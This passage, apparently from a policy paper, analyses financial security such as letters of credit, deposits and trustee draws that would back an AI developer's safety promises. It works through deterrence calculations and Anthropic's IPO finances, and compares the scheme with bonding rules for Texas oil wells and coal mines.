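The agreement could reduce the danger by explaining how the parties arrived at the sum. It might estimate the costs of a late evaluation, of tracing customers who had misused the model and of monitoring for further misuse, as well as the risk to the public. A court might not count the risk to the public, which would probably be the largest item.

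Alternatively, the contract could treat the $250 million as the price of a right to release the model without a certificate. But courts often disregard such wording and look at the substance of the agreement, and the change would turn the developer's safety promise into an option to pay for permission.

English law is more favourable. Its courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that interest can go beyond compensation for a loss. A charity set up to reduce AI risks would have a good argument that it has such an interest. The parties might therefore choose English law for their agreement.

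A statute could also solve the problem, because the rule limits private agreements, not what a legislature can impose. But the statute would be subject to the limits on government action. Under a federal scheme, the jury right might require the parties to argue their dispute before any money is paid. The money could be paid first under a private scheme, but the recipient might have to return part of it.

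### Which breaches a developer can cure

A developer can cure a late report by delivering it, but it can't cure the release of a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep them, copy them and remove the safeguards. A developer that releases a model only through its own servers can withdraw the model, but can't undo what customers have already done with it.

A single cure period would therefore be too long for some breaches and too short for others. If it were 30 days and the new model earned $10 million a day, the developer could release the model without a certificate, earn $300 million and withdraw the model on the last day without losing any of its $250 million security. If the period were two days, a developer might lose money because an auditor fell ill.

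The right period varies even among documents. The draft clause treats a delay of up to ten business days as insubstantial. That suits a quarterly report, but a delay that long would defeat the purpose of the incident-reporting deadlines in the FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

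Gaps in safeguards need a longer cure period, because engineers have to fix them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days after receiving a verifier's report to describe what it had done or intended to do about the problems. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether this was adequate. The bill's timetable covers the developer's plans, so the terms of the security could add a deadline for carrying them out. The cure period might start when the verifier gives its opinion, no later than 21 days after the developer receives the report, and last as long as the verifier thinks the repair should take.

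The draft clause should therefore include a schedule with a separate cure period for each default except the release of weights, which should have none. It should also limit how often a developer can use the right to cure. Otherwise a developer could release every new model a few days early and withdraw it whenever the trustee noticed.

### Taking part of the money or all of it

If the trustee takes the whole $250 million for the first breach, the developer has no more money at stake and little financial reason to withdraw the model. A graduated draw preserves some of that incentive. For example, the agreement could let the trustee take $10 million for each day that an uncertified model stays on sale, so the money would last 25 days. A trustee would probably also be more willing to draw a modest sum than the full amount, and courts are less likely to see a graduated charge as a penalty or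 an excessive fine. US rules for subsidised broadband also have several stages of default.

The drawback of graduated draws is that a developer may treat the daily charge as a fee for continuing the breach. If the model earns $15 million a day, the developer still makes a profit. Graduated draws also require more paperwork, and the developer could dispute each one. They make little sense when the breach is publishing the model's weights, since the developer can't reduce the damage much by acting on the second day. In that case, the trustee should draw the whole sum at once.

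### A worked timeline

The timeline below applies these ideas to the invented case, with a private trustee and a letter of credit. The periods are illustrative except the bank's, which is the legal maximum of seven business days. In one version, the developer offers the uncertified model through its own servers. In the other, it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Day 0 is a Monday, and there are no public holidays.

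| Step | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Trustee sends notice | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Developer replies | By day 3 | By day 3 |
| Evaluator decides whether a certificate covers the model | By day 7 | By day 4 |
| Cure period ends | Day 8 | No cure period |
| Trustee presents the signed statements to the bank | Day 9 | Day 4 |
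| Bank pays into a separate account | By day 18 | By day 15 |
| Developer may start arbitration | Until day 48 | Until day 45 |
| Arbitrator decides | By day 138 | By day 135 |

In the first version, the developer replies that it has only retrained an older model, and that the older model's certificate is still valid. The evaluator disagrees on day 7, and the developer withdraws the model on day 8. The model was on sale on nine days, so the trustee draws $90 million. The developer could have limited this to $20 million by withdrawing the model on day 1 and continuing the dispute while it was offline. If the developer had left the model on sale, the trustee could have drawn more each week, and the charge would have reached $250 million on day 24.

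If the arbitrator later finds that the old certificate did cover the model, the trustee returns the $90 million to the developer, along with the roughly $1.2 million it earned over 120 days at 4 per cent. But the developer gets nothing for the sales it lost after day 8. A developer confident of its case might therefore risk leaving the model on sale.

Once weights are published, the developer can't cure the breach, but its reply might show that the files belong to an older model that was already public, or that a thief published them. Neither would be a release under the draft clause. If the evaluator rejects this defence, the trustee draws the full $250 million. A refund on day 135 would include about $3.3 million in interest.

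Keeping the proceeds untouched for four months protects the developer but delays any remedial work. The agreement could let the trustee spend, say, $10 million immediately on the missing evaluation. It would then have to specify who bears that cost if the developer wins.

The developer could ask a court for an injunction at three points. Before the trustee goes to the bank, the developer could ask the court to stop the trustee from signing. It would normally have to show harm that money can't repair, which is difficult when the harm is a temporary loss of money. Between the presentation and the payment, it could try to stop the bank from paying, but it would need to show forgery or material fraud. After the payment, it could ask the court to freeze the separate account. This should be easier, because keeping the money in place does little harm to the trustee.

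The timeline would not work for a federal agency if the jury right applies, because the trial would have to come before the draw. The bank might not pay until years after day 18.

### Stopping the model itself

In both versions, the trustee cannot take the model off the market. The developer can reimburse the bank and keep selling it. The trustee would have more power if the developer agreed in the contract that a court may order it to withdraw an uncertified model. A judge would still have to grant the order, but could do so before the bank had paid. The order could stop the developer from hosting the weights, although it couldn't retrieve copies that others had downloaded.

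A public authority would have stronger tools under the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could seek penalties and an injunction requiring a large developer to comply with its published framework. The injunction would help if the framework contained the broken promise and the developer hadn't already amended it.

The Commerce Department's emergency orders would be faster. An order would take effect as soon as the department served it, and it would also cover modified versions of the model unless the order excluded them. After a provisional order, the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The developer couldn't challenge the provisional order in court until the department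 had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Filing a lawsuit wouldn't automatically suspend either order. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the department to persuade a judge first.

Under the House bill, a developer would normally have a chance to respond and fix the problem before the department issued a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. Once the order was issued, the developer would have to stop without waiting for the expedited hearing, but it would pay a penalty only after losing in court. This sequence makes sense for a catastrophe, because a few weeks' delay matters much more in stopping a dangerous model than in collecting a fine. But the department could issue such an order only for imminent catastrophic risks. If the developer in the invented case releases a model that is merely untested, the department may have no grounds for an order,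 and nobody can know how dangerous the model is until an evaluator has tested it.

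## How large the sum must be, and what it costs the developer

Because the trustee can't take the model off the market, the security has to deter the developer from releasing it. Whether $250 million is enough depends mainly on how much the developer would gain from the release and how likely it thinks a draw is.

### The condition for deterrence

Let G be the profit that the developer expects from breaking its promise, and p the probability that the trustee then draws on the security. In a draw the developer loses the secured sum, B. It also loses S, the value of everything else that a breach would cost it at that point, such as fines and departing customers. A developer that cares only about expected profit keeps its promise if

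p(B + S) ≥ G,

so the security must be at least

B ≥ G/p − S.

If S is zero, security of $250 million deters a developer from breaches worth up to $225 million when a draw is 90 per cent likely, but only up to $25 million when it is 10 per cent likely.

The probability of a draw is lower than the probability that someone notices the breach, because the evaluator and the trustee must also both sign, and the draw must survive any later challenge. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, p is only about 41 per cent. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p.

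The trustee might also draw by mistake on a developer that has kept its promise. If this happens with probability e, keeping the promise reduces the developer's expected loss by only (p − e)(B + S). With p at 0.5 and e at 0.1, the required total of B and S is a quarter larger than it would be without mistaken draws. If the trustee were equally likely to draw whether or not the developer kept its promise, no sum would deter a breach.

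### What security adds to a fine

A government could ask for security to back a fine that the law already imposes, but this adds nothing to the developer's expected loss if the government would have collected the fine anyway. Suppose a court imposes a fine F with probability p, and the government then collects it with probability q. The expected loss is pqF without security and pF with it, so the security adds p(1 − q)F.

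For a $100 million fine with p at 0.5, that comes to $2.5 million if the government would have collected 95 per cent of the time, and $30 million if it would have collected 40 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent case might apply to a start-up that is running out of money. For today's leading developers, q is close to one, and security for the fines in New York's act would hardly affect their decisions.

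To influence a leading developer, the forfeited security has to be a loss on top of any fine, as it is in the invented case. If a law let the developer deduct the forfeited money from its fine, the security would add deterrence only to the extent that it exceeded the fine.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer has revenue of $12 billion a quarter, or $8 billion in two months. By skipping an evaluation, it can release a model two months early, which raises its revenue over those months by 10 per cent, or $800 million. If it keeps 40 per cent of that as profit, G is $320 million. If we ignore S, the security must be $640 million when p is 0.5 and $3.2 billion when p is 0.1.

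The $250 million in the invented case would therefore not deter this developer even if a draw were certain. The graduated charge of $10 million a day would be a better deterrent to a short breach, since the developer gains only about $5.2 million a day. But the charge would use up the $250 million after 25 days while the gains continued, so a breach of more than about 48 days would be profitable.

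Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The example's assumption of $12 billion was about right for the second quarter but much too low for the third.

The 40 per cent margin looks low. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Most of the company's computing bill goes on research, training and internal use, and an early release needn't increase that spending. But Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, so new customers might displace existing ones or the company's own research. The extra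 profit would then be smaller than these margins suggest.

The table shows how the required security changes with the assumptions. Every row assumes a release two months early, 10 per cent more revenue and no other sanctions. The annual costs are for the larger security, at a fee of 1.25 per cent for a letter of credit and a net cost of 6 per cent for cash.

| Quarterly revenue and margin | Gain from breach | Security if p = 0.5 | Security if p = 0.1 | Letter, per year | Cash, per year |
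|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion, 40% | $0.32 billion | $0.64 billion | $3.2 billion | $40 million | $192 million |
| $16.96 billion, 40% | $0.45 billion | $0.90 billion | $4.5 billion | $57 million | $271 million |
| $16.96 billion, 66% | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $93 million | $448 million |

A fixed sum would soon be too small for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in one quarter, so a security set in June would have been about a third smaller relative to revenue by September. The agreement could instead set the sum as a share of revenue and adjust it every quarter. The $3.2 billion in the example is 6.7 per cent of a year's revenue.

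These figures count only two months of sales, but some of the new customers may stay for years, and investors may value the company more highly for being ahead. Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If an early release raised that by 1 per cent, shareholders would gain $20 billion, and the security would have to be $40 billion at p = 0.5. A public draw might also lower the share price, which would increase S. Nobody can estimate either effect reliably in advance, so the table's figures are closer to a minimum than to a safe choice.

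### What a letter of credit costs

The bank's fee on a $3.2 billion letter of credit is $40 million a year at a rate of 1.25 per cent. That rate comes from Anthropic's borrowing terms. In September 2026 a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley gave the company a five-year, $15 billion revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the interest would be 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if Anthropic had an A credit rating, and 1.25 points above it at BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

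Those are margins on loans, and the Business Times doesn't report a fee for letters of credit. Banks often charge a similar margin for both, because both carry the risk of not being repaid. On that assumption, the $3.2 billion letter would cost between $24 million and $40 million a year. The chip maker AMD pays a margin of 0.50 to 0.80 percentage points on its own facility, depending on its credit rating. At that margin, the letter would cost between $16 million and $26 million a year.

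Anthropic might have to pay more than any of these rates. In October the three main rating agencies had not yet published ratings for the company, according to The Business Times. But the commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. These accounts seem to conflict, unless the rating comes from another agency or applies to a related company's debt.

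The letter would also use up credit that the developer might need for something else. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, pays between 0.04 and 0.10 per cent a year on credit it hasn't used, and separate fees for letters of credit. At those rates, keeping $3.2 billion of credit in reserve costs $1.3 million to $3.2 million a year. If the developer turns that credit into a letter for the trustee, it pays far more and can no longer borrow the money in an emergency.

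A bank's fee for a letter of credit depends on whether it expects the developer to repay it, and hardly at all on whether the developer's models are safe. A reckless developer with plenty of cash would therefore pay less than a careful one with little. Any incentive to be careful has to come from the risk of losing the secured sum.

### What a deposit costs

A $3.2 billion deposit would cost the developer $192 million a year if its cost of capital is 10 per cent and the Treasury bills in the deposit earn 4 per cent. A frontier developer's true cost of capital is hard to determine, but one indication is the interest on notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom, its chip supplier, to pay some of its chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during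 what the contract calls a "Breach Period". At those rates, the deposit would cost $160 million or $288 million a year after subtracting the 4 per cent earned on the bills. The comparison is rough because the notes can pay only for chip leases and can convert into shares.

A developer with a large reserve might pay much less. If it would have held Treasury bills anyway, it can move them to a custodian without losing interest, and it gives up only the freedom to spend them. A deposit can therefore be cheaper than a letter of credit for a cash-rich company, although a letter is usually cheaper for a company that is short of cash.

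With either a deposit or a letter of credit, the developer also risks losing money to a mistaken draw. A 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly losing $3.2 billion is an expected loss of $32 million a year before any refund, nearly as much as the bank's fee. A sensible developer would probably bargain harder over the choice of trustee than over the fee.

### Whether Anthropic could afford it

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, dates from 26 October. A week later the company added third-quarter figures, which show $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A deposit of $3.2 billion would be 2.4 per cent of that amount and equal about 17 days of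 revenue at the third quarter's pace.

UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) cites a broader figure from Fortune of $146.6 billion, which includes available bank credit. This implies that Anthropic had used almost none of its $15 billion credit facility. The company then received about $79.4 billion from the share offering in November, and chip makers and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

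Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases through 2045, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the $518 billion in earlier press reports came from a confidential draft and had a different basis. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts.

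Anthropic's income is less certain than its bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. If demand fell sharply, the $3.2 billion security would still be small compared with a year's computing bills, but the company would badly want it back. It would also be more tempted to release a model early, and the trustee would have to refuse any request to reduce the security.

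For now, Anthropic can afford to secure a promise. The annual fee on a $3.2 billion letter of credit would be about a twentieth of 1 per cent of what the company raised in its share sale. On the day of the sale its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. But thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If that reading is right, the company would refuse a broad security for reasons that have little to do with the fee.

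### Whether banks would issue the letter

Banks limit how much they have at risk with any one customer, partly because their regulators require it. When Anthropic was enlarging its credit facility, it asked its most active lenders for about $1.25 billion each, the next group for close to $1 billion, and the rest for $750 million or less, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO*. A $3.2 billion letter would require at least three of the most active lenders, even if each put its whole commitment toward it. The developer would probably have to spread it over more banks.

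Some of these banks already have other business that depends on Anthropic. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging part of a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. A bank that also issued a letter of credit for Anthropic's safety commitments could lose money on both if Anthropic got into difficulty. Anthropic could reassure the bank by depositing cash as collateral, but it would then lose the use of that cash and still pay the fee.

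The $40 billion security that might offset a 1 per cent rise in the share price is much larger than the facility. Support on that scale does exist in the industry. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying for its leased chips, and its liability could reach about $43 billion, according to UA.News. But Broadcom profits from selling the chips, and the lenders can resell them if Anthropic defaults. A company that guaranteed a safety promise would not gain sales from it and would have no asset to resell if the promise were broken.

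### Security that data centres already give for power

AI companies and their landlords already provide financial security to power companies. A power company may build a substation and new lines for a data centre that never opens, and its other customers could have to pay for them. Power companies therefore often ask large new users for a letter of credit or a guarantee before starting construction.

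According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre operator's contract to buy power. That is twice the security in the invented case. Some of Anthropic's arrangements for power and data centres last 20 years and require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The guarantee is weaker than a letter of credit because only Anthropic, not a bank, has promised to pay.

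Data-centre operators also use letters of credit. Core Scientific signed a credit agreement in August that lets it obtain up to $500 million in letters of credit and borrow up to $100 million (Core Scientific, 2026). Operators can use such letters to reassure landlords and suppliers as well as power companies.

Regulators may soon change what these customers must provide. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic had said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but it was still working out how to treat capacity it leases in existing ones.

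These arrangements show that the industry is familiar with sums of several hundred million dollars, and that companies will provide security when they can't get something important without it. A power company can refuse to connect a data centre, and it can estimate what it would lose if the customer disappeared. With voluntary security for a safety commitment, no private trustee can block the release of a model, and the loss from an untested model is much harder to estimate.

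### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets could spend $100 million on a safeguard that reduces the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The safeguard reduces the expected harm by $500 million, five times its price. But the developer can lose only $5 billion in an accident, so the safeguard reduces its owners' expected loss by only $50 million, and they would rather not pay for it.

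Security for the developer's accident liability would help only a little. It would stop the owners from paying out the company's $5 billion as dividends before an accident, but it wouldn't add to the company's assets. A bank wouldn't cover the shortfall either, because it would issue a larger letter of credit only if it expected the developer to repay it.

The same assets are more effective as security for conduct. If the developer forfeits $500 million for leaving out the safeguard, and p is 0.5, leaving it out costs an expected $250 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. A tenth of the company's assets is enough because the trustee can draw whenever the developer breaks its promise, while a victim can sue only after a rare accident.

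The assurance bond, an idea from environmental economics, is more ambitious. Before starting a risky project, a company deposits enough to cover the worst damage that experts think the project could cause. The company earns interest on the deposit and gets it back in stages as it shows that the worst outcomes can't happen or haven't happened. The company has to prove that the project is safe, whereas ordinary liability requires victims to prove that it harmed them. This gives the company a financial reason to pay for the research needed to prove this.

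A deposit large enough to cover the worst case is impractical for frontier AI. A deposit of $100 billion would take up three quarters of the cash Anthropic held in September and cost $6 billion a year at a net rate of 6 per cent. Few companies could provide such a sum, and the requirement would also stop projects whose benefits outweighed their risks. Experts' estimates of the worst case would differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and some experts would say no sum could cover it.

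A government holding $100 billion would also be tempted to find reasons not to return it. The developer would demand protection against that, and the agreement would have to specify what evidence was enough for a refund. This is reasonably clear when a mining company has filled in its pits, but much less so when a model's weights are public, because somebody may find a dangerous use for them ten years later.

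Part of the idea would still work on a smaller scale if the refund depended on how easy the developer was to monitor. Suppose the developer gave the evaluator direct access to its release records, and this raised p from 0.1 to 0.5. In the example, the trustee could then reduce the security from $3.2 billion to $640 million without weakening the deterrent, and the developer would save $32 million a year in fees.

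### A penalty that becomes a price

Attaching a sum to a promise may make people more willing to break it. A developer's staff may regard an uncertified release as simply wrong when there is no security. Once the company has posted $250 million, its finance department can compare that sum with the expected sales and, if the sales are larger, may argue that the company is entitled to pay and go ahead with the release.

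Suppose that the company's sense of obligation and concern for its reputation together deter any breach that would earn it less than $200 million. If the security weakens this deterrent to $50 million but adds an expected loss of $125 million, the total falls to $175 million, and a breach becomes more likely. A small security is therefore riskier than a large one, and may be worse than none.

How much this matters for frontier developers is uncertain. A publicly traded company may already weigh its safety promises against their cost. If so, it has less sense of obligation to lose. The agreement can also make clear that the money doesn't buy permission. It could state that the promise remains in force after a draw, require the developer to announce the breach publicly, and bar any further release until the developer has obtained the missing certificate. These terms would help only if the sum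 was also large enough that paying it was clearly worse for the developer than keeping the promise.

### A reason to hide a breach

A larger security also gives the developer more reason to avoid being caught. If a developer with $640 million at stake could reduce the probability of a draw from 0.5 to 0.1 by hiding what it had done, hiding it would be worth up to $256 million. The developer might restrict access to records or discourage staff from writing down their concerns. Increasing B can therefore lower p, which offsets part of the increase's effect.

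Requiring the developer to deliver a certificate makes hiding harder, because the missing certificate is itself the evidence. The requirement doesn't help if the developer conceals the release of a model, for instance by giving a few large customers early access. Rewards for employees who report such a release would raise p, and so would an additional draw for deliberate concealment.

The trustee could also take less from a developer that reports its own breach. If the developer thinks a hidden breach has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a draw, it will report the breach only if that costs it no more than 30 per cent of the security. This discount doesn't require a larger security. With a gain of $320 million and a 30 per cent chance of a draw, the security (B) already has to be about $1.07 billion, and 30 per cent of that is $320 million. A developer that commits a breach and reports it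 then makes no profit, and one that hides the breach does no better on average. A larger discount would make reporting more attractive, but a developer could then profit by planning to commit a breach and report it.

### After the money has gone

A graduated draw gives the developer a reason to end a breach only while the money left in the security outweighs the gain still to come. Halfway through the two months in the example, the developer could still earn $160 million, so at least $320 million must remain if p is 0.5. Drawing about $10.5 million a day from a security of $640 million keeps the balance at about twice the remaining gain throughout the two months.

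Requiring new security after a draw would help if the developer had cash to spare. But if the developer relied on a letter of credit, the bank might be unwilling to issue another after just paying out on the first.

### Smaller developers

A requirement to provide $3.2 billion would shut out every small competitor, and the largest developers might welcome it for that reason. Security in proportion to revenue would be fairer. A developer with revenue of $600 million a year, just above New York's threshold for a large developer, has an eightieth of the revenue in the example, so on the same assumptions it would need to provide $40 million at p = 0.1.

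The smaller developer would probably pay more for each dollar of security, however. If its bank required cash collateral for the full amount, the letter would cost the 1.25 per cent fee plus 6 per cent for tying up the cash, or $2.9 million a year. That is about 0.5 per cent of its revenue, nearly six times the large developer's share of less than 0.1 per cent, but still modest compared with what such a company spends on computing.

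A small developer may also have more to gain in proportion to its size. If an early release would double its revenue for two months, G would be $40 million, and at p = 0.1 the developer would have to provide $400 million, two thirds of its annual revenue. For such a company, close monitoring is better than a larger sum, because raising p to 0.5 reduces the security to $80 million. A government that wanted to protect competition could pay for the monitoring.

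### Gains too large for any security

To deter a breach, a deposit only has to exceed what the developer would gain from it, not the cost of a catastrophe, which no deposit could match. The gain from releasing a model two months early may be less than a billion dollars.

But the gain may sometimes be enormous too. According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its AI systems improve their successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer that thought an early release would decide that contest might value that release at 10 per cent of a $2 trillion company, or $200 billion. At p = 0.5 the security would have to be $400 billion, about three times Anthropic's cash in September, and no group of banks would provide it.

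The parties can partly avoid this by securing earlier steps. Halfway through training, a developer doesn't know whether it has a winning model, and skipping an evaluation might save it only a week. If a week's head start is worth $50 million, a security of $100 million is enough at p = 0.5. The evaluator would then have at least one set of results before the developer had $200 billion to gain by ignoring them.

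## What happened where regulators required such security

The calculations so far assume that companies respond to the threat of losing money they have put up. American regulators have long required security from oil and gas producers, coal miners and rural internet companies, and their experience partly tests that assumption.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a small company may prefer to leave the well open and go out of business. The state then has to plug the "orphan well" at public expense.

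Fines did little to prevent this. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015) cites a review of 2001 and 2002, when the state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, imposed about $5.2 million in penalties and collected about $1.7 million, or roughly a third. Usually the offender had gone out of business and had no assets.

Texas introduced bonds in 1991, but a producer that had complied with the rules for four years could instead pay a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year. Producers chose this option in 76 per cent of licence renewals. The legislature abolished the option in June 2001, and from March 2002 every producer needed a bond when it next renewed its annual licence. The amount was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells and $250,000 for 100 or more.

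Producers could deposit cash, but 97 per cent of those with bonds bought a surety bond from an insurer or a letter of credit from a bank. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year, but the rate could exceed 10 or 15 per cent for a company with weak finances or a poor safety record. At those rates, a $25,000 bond would cost a sound company about $500 a year and a risky one $3,750 or more. If the state claimed on the bond, the insurer would pay and then seek repayment from the producer.

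Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the timing of the renewals to measure the bonds' effect. Each producer's renewal month depended on when it first applied for a licence, possibly decades earlier. Producers that renewed in February 2002 were therefore much like those that renewed in March, except that only the March group needed a bond. A sudden difference between the two groups is probably due to the bond rather than to oil prices or new technology.

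According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal level of about 10 per cent. Small companies accounted for nearly all of the increase. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at about 7 per cent.

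The companies that left after the rule took effect also abandoned fewer wells, about three a month in total, compared with about 16 a month before it. Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging fell by about 23 per cent. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by about 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. Small companies also produced about 5 per cent less oil and gas once they had bonds, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

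The evidence on departures is the strongest, because it relies on the staggered renewal dates. The figures for violations and blowouts come from a simpler comparison of the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any producer needed a bond under it. Some producers may have cleaned up early to get a cheaper bond, but something else may also have changed in Texas that summer. Boomhower checked the Railroad Commission's other new rules from 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, which reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 per cent. The Louisiana data are annual and cover far fewer companies, so they mainly rule out a national cause.

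The count of orphan wells may also have a weakness. In the 2015 version of the study, Boomhower took the count from a list of wells that the state had not yet plugged by March 2014. If bond money helped the state plug wells faster, part of the apparent improvement came from the state's plugging. It is unclear how often Texas claimed on the bonds.

The bonds' effect is a little surprising because they were so small. A company with 100 wells had to provide only $2,500 per well, while NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical plugging costs today at $20,000 to $180,000. The insurers may explain this, because they could inspect a producer's work, charge the producer more or demand collateral from outside the business. A reckless owner therefore had more to lose than the bond. A bank that issues a letter of credit for an AI developer is unlikely to supervise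 the developer this way.

The bonds may also have driven out some companies that were careful but short of money. A newspaper in Midland warned that they could close thousands of "honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators", and Boomhower accepts that the cost of collateral and paperwork could exclude producers whose work was worth its risks.

The bonds also did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. In May 2025 the Texas legislature passed a bill that requires companies to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years. The Texas Tribune (2025) described it as the first legislative step in years on a problem that taxpayers were increasingly paying for.

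For frontier AI, the most important result is that the largest producers hardly reacted. The study's largest fifth included companies with revenue of little more than roughly $1 million a year, while New York's definition of a large AI developer starts at $500 million. The Texas bonds worked on companies that could otherwise have escaped their debts through bankruptcy, which the leading AI developers can't easily do now. The study therefore supports requiring security from small or fragile developers. It doesn't test whether a rich company would behave better if it could lose a large sum on top of its ordinary liabilities, as in the invented case.

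### Coal mines and the promise in place of security

Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine, for example by regrading and replanting it, and to provide security for the full estimated cost before they start mining. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in security in 2017. Surety bonds made up 76 per cent, and collateral such as cash, property and letters of credit made up another 12 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent, almost $1.2 billion, consisted of "self-bonds", which are only a company's promise to pay, accepted because the regulator considers the company rich enough to need no other security.

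The 1977 law let states accept self-bonds from companies with a history of solvency. When the federal mining office wrote detailed rules in 1983, it reasoned that some companies were so sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt. It also wanted rules that officials could apply without hiring financial experts. A company could therefore qualify with an A credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25 per cent of its tangible net worth in the country.

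These tests had several weaknesses. They relied on past accounts, but a coal company's finances can deteriorate quickly when prices fall. A subsidiary could qualify on its own accounts even if its parent was in trouble and might take its assets. State officials also didn't necessarily know how much a company had self-bonded in other states, so they couldn't be sure it was below the 25 per cent limit.

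In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Wyoming had found in 2015 that one of them was too weak financially to keep self-bonding. It gave the company an order to put up other security for the $411 million involved, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. The state could have stopped it from mining, but the company would then have had no income to pay for restoring the land. Wyoming let it keep mining without valid security in return for a claim of $61 million, about 15 per cent of the self-bond, that would rank ahead of other creditors' claims.

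The company replaced the self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the order. The other two companies also replaced theirs or were expected to. The National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited "a single instance" of a self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. That is a fair point about the outcome, but for those 17 months Wyoming depended on a bankrupt company finding a guarantor.

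Regulators and companies retreated from self-bonds. Wyoming Public Media (2018) cites a campaign group's estimate that self-bonding fell by 78 per cent between 2015 and 2018. But the rules hardly changed. The federal office advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, then withdrew the advice after a presidential order to review burdens on energy companies. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal mines. Another federal agency had already abolished it for metal mines in 2001, after similar bankruptcies. GAO found that, among the energy and mining industries it reviewed, federal rules still allowed self-bonds only for coal.

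An AI regulator would face the same temptation to accept a company's own promise. A promise from a company as rich as Anthropic would probably be good for now, so requiring a bank's guarantee of $250 million may look pointless. But if the company's revenue collapsed, demanding security then would take money it needed to survive, and the regulator, like Wyoming, might decide not to insist.

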